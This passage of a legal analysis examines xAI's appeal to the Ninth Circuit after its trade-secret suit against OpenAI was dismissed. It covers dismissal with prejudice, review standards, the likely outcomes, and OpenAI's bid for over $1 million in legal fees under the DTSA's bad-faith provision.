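The request may have hurt xAI. A plaintiff that wants leave to amend should tell the judge what it would add, and xAI was in effect telling Lin that it had nothing to add yet. She would have had to guess whether a fourth complaint, counting the original, might succeed. Dismissing the case without prejudice, though, would have burdened OpenAI little and let xAI sue again if it found the evidence. Under the DTSA's three-year limit, xAI would have had until roughly August 2028, counting from its discovery of Li's upload.

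Dismissal with prejudice is much harsher if the evidence does turn up. If Li testified in 2027 that an OpenAI manager had asked him for the code, xAI could not simply file the same claim again. It could ask Lin to reopen the case under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers newly discovered evidence. xAI would have to ask within a year of the judgment and show that it could not have found the evidence earlier with reasonable diligence. Lin has now told xAI twice that it should have investigated sooner, so she might not be receptive.

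### xAI's arguments on appeal

In its August opening brief, xAI accuses OpenAI of running a coordinated campaign to poach its engineers and acquire trade secrets through them, according to MLex. It argues that Lin misapplied the DTSA and improperly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees. It also says her decision sets "an impossibly high bar for pleading trade secret claims".

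The first argument is most promising against the passive receipt ruling, because that ruling depends on what the statute means. The rest of the June decision is mostly about what xAI had and hadn't alleged, so it is harder to call a misapplication of the DTSA.

How much the former employees' allegations matter depends on what they corroborate. If another engineer said that OpenAI's interviewers had pressed him for unpublished details of Grok, Li's interview would look less routine, and Lin would have been wrong to consider it in isolation. If former employees confirmed only that OpenAI was recruiting hard at xAI, or that Li knew a lot about reinforcement learning, their accounts would add little, because both facts are consistent with OpenAI's innocent explanation.

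xAI also warned that the decision was "supplying a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability". One can imagine the route. A company messages a competitor's engineers on an app that can delete its messages, asks them broad questions in interviews, lets them volunteer whatever they like, and never requests a file. It then uses what it has learned only on its own servers, where nobody outside can see.

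The warning is overstated as a criticism of Lin's ruling on interview questions. A company that asks only general questions can't count on getting secrets in reply, and an engineer who reveals one is still liable. The warning has more force against the ruling on passive receipt. Under that ruling, a company whose interviewers knowingly listen to stolen secrets becomes liable only when it uses them or passes them on, and a competitor can hardly ever see whether an AI company has used them.

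Lin worried that employers would be unable to interview anyone without risking a lawsuit, while xAI worries that they could learn secrets in interviews without being held liable. A court could avoid both outcomes by protecting open-ended questions but holding companies liable when their staff knowingly listen to a secret. That would be a modest change to the law as Lin described it. It would help xAI only if the judges also found enough in the complaint to suggest that Li revealed a secret and that someone at OpenAI recognized it.

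### What the Ninth Circuit can do

The Ninth Circuit reviews a dismissal of this kind *de novo*, which means that three judges will apply the plausibility standard to the second amended complaint without giving any weight to Lin's view. This is better for xAI than an appeal after a jury trial, in which judges defer heavily to the jury on the facts. But a mistake in Lin's reasoning is not enough for xAI to win, because the judges can uphold her result for any reason that the record supports, as the court did in *Carr v. AutoNation*.

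xAI gets less favorable treatment on its request for another chance. Appeals courts generally leave the decision on leave to amend to the trial judge unless she abused her discretion, and that discretion is especially broad when the plaintiff has amended before. They do look afresh at whether an amendment would be futile. The appeal also concerns the last complaint, so xAI will probably be unable to bring back any claims that Lin dismissed in February and that it chose not to repeat in March.

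If the Ninth Circuit affirms, xAI can ask a larger panel of its judges to rehear the case or ask the Supreme Court to take it, but both courts usually refuse such requests. The effect on other cases would depend on whether the judges publish their opinion. A published opinion would bind federal trial courts in nine western states, including California and Washington, where a large share of American technology companies have their headquarters. An unpublished one would end xAI's case but have little effect on others.

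If the appeals court reverses the dismissal, the case would go back to the trial court and, most likely, into discovery, where xAI could ask for Chen's messages and the names of the people who interviewed Li. xAI would still have to prove its claims, but this would be a large practical victory because the lack of such evidence defeated both complaints. The appeals court could instead tell Lin only to let xAI amend again, in which case xAI would need new facts to add.

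xAI's biggest obstacle is probably the gap between the slides and the interview. It affects both versions of the claim: OpenAI cannot have induced Li to reveal the secrets on those slides, or knowingly acquired them from him, if he never revealed them. xAI could win the argument about passive receipt and the argument about the word "confidential" and still lose the appeal.

As of early December 2026, the opening brief is the latest known filing, and there is no known hearing date or decision. OpenAI's answering brief was due 30 days after the opening brief under the federal appeals rules, though extensions are common. Civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit often take more than a year, so the lack of a ruling doesn't indicate which way the judges are leaning.

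### OpenAI's request for legal fees

Hours after xAI gave notice of its appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses. According to The Next Web, OpenAI argued that the lawsuit "should never have been filed". In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even when it wins. The DTSA makes an exception if the losing side brought its claim in bad faith, and a court can infer bad faith from circumstantial evidence.

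OpenAI had already accused xAI of bad faith in its October 2025 answer. The last of its fourteen defenses was that xAI's claims were "frivolous, unreasonable, and brought in bad faith", according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Fires Back*. Mondaq also notes that the meaning of bad faith under the DTSA is unsettled. Tests vary somewhat between courts in different parts of the country, but most require both a baseless claim and an improper motive.

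OpenAI says xAI sued as a tactic to discourage its own employees from leaving for a competitor. In its October answer, OpenAI pointed out that xAI never sought a restraining order against it and waited five days to serve it with the complaint, while Musk was already posting about the suit. In April, OpenAI accused xAI of rushing to court because it was "all too eager to intimidate the employees" who were leaving.

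The stronger of these points is that xAI didn't seek a restraining order against OpenAI. It got one against Li within five days of suing him, so it could act quickly when it thought its code was in danger. If it really believed OpenAI had the same code, it would probably have sought similar protection. But a plaintiff needs evidence to get such an order, and xAI had far more against Li than against OpenAI. A company that honestly suspected OpenAI but had little evidence would also have held off.

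OpenAI also has to show that the claim was baseless, and xAI's two losses on motions to dismiss do not establish that. xAI had good reason to think that an engineer on his way to OpenAI had taken its code, since he had allegedly confessed to it. In February, Lin thought the suit was strong enough to let xAI try again. OpenAI has a stronger argument about the second amended complaint, because Lin had by then told xAI what was missing, and xAI responded with slides that it could not show were part of the interview. Lin could limit an award to the costs of that later stage.

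Even so, OpenAI will probably struggle to get the money, because under *RJB Wholesale* a meritless claim is not enough by itself. Lin criticized xAI for suing before it had investigated properly, but that is closer to carelessness than malice. The best evidence of malice would be internal xAI messages about why it sued, and OpenAI probably has few, if any, of those because the case ended before discovery got far.

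Lin is not known to have ruled on the request. She may prefer to wait for the Ninth Circuit's decision, because only a prevailing party can recover fees under this provision, and a reversal would mean OpenAI had not yet prevailed.
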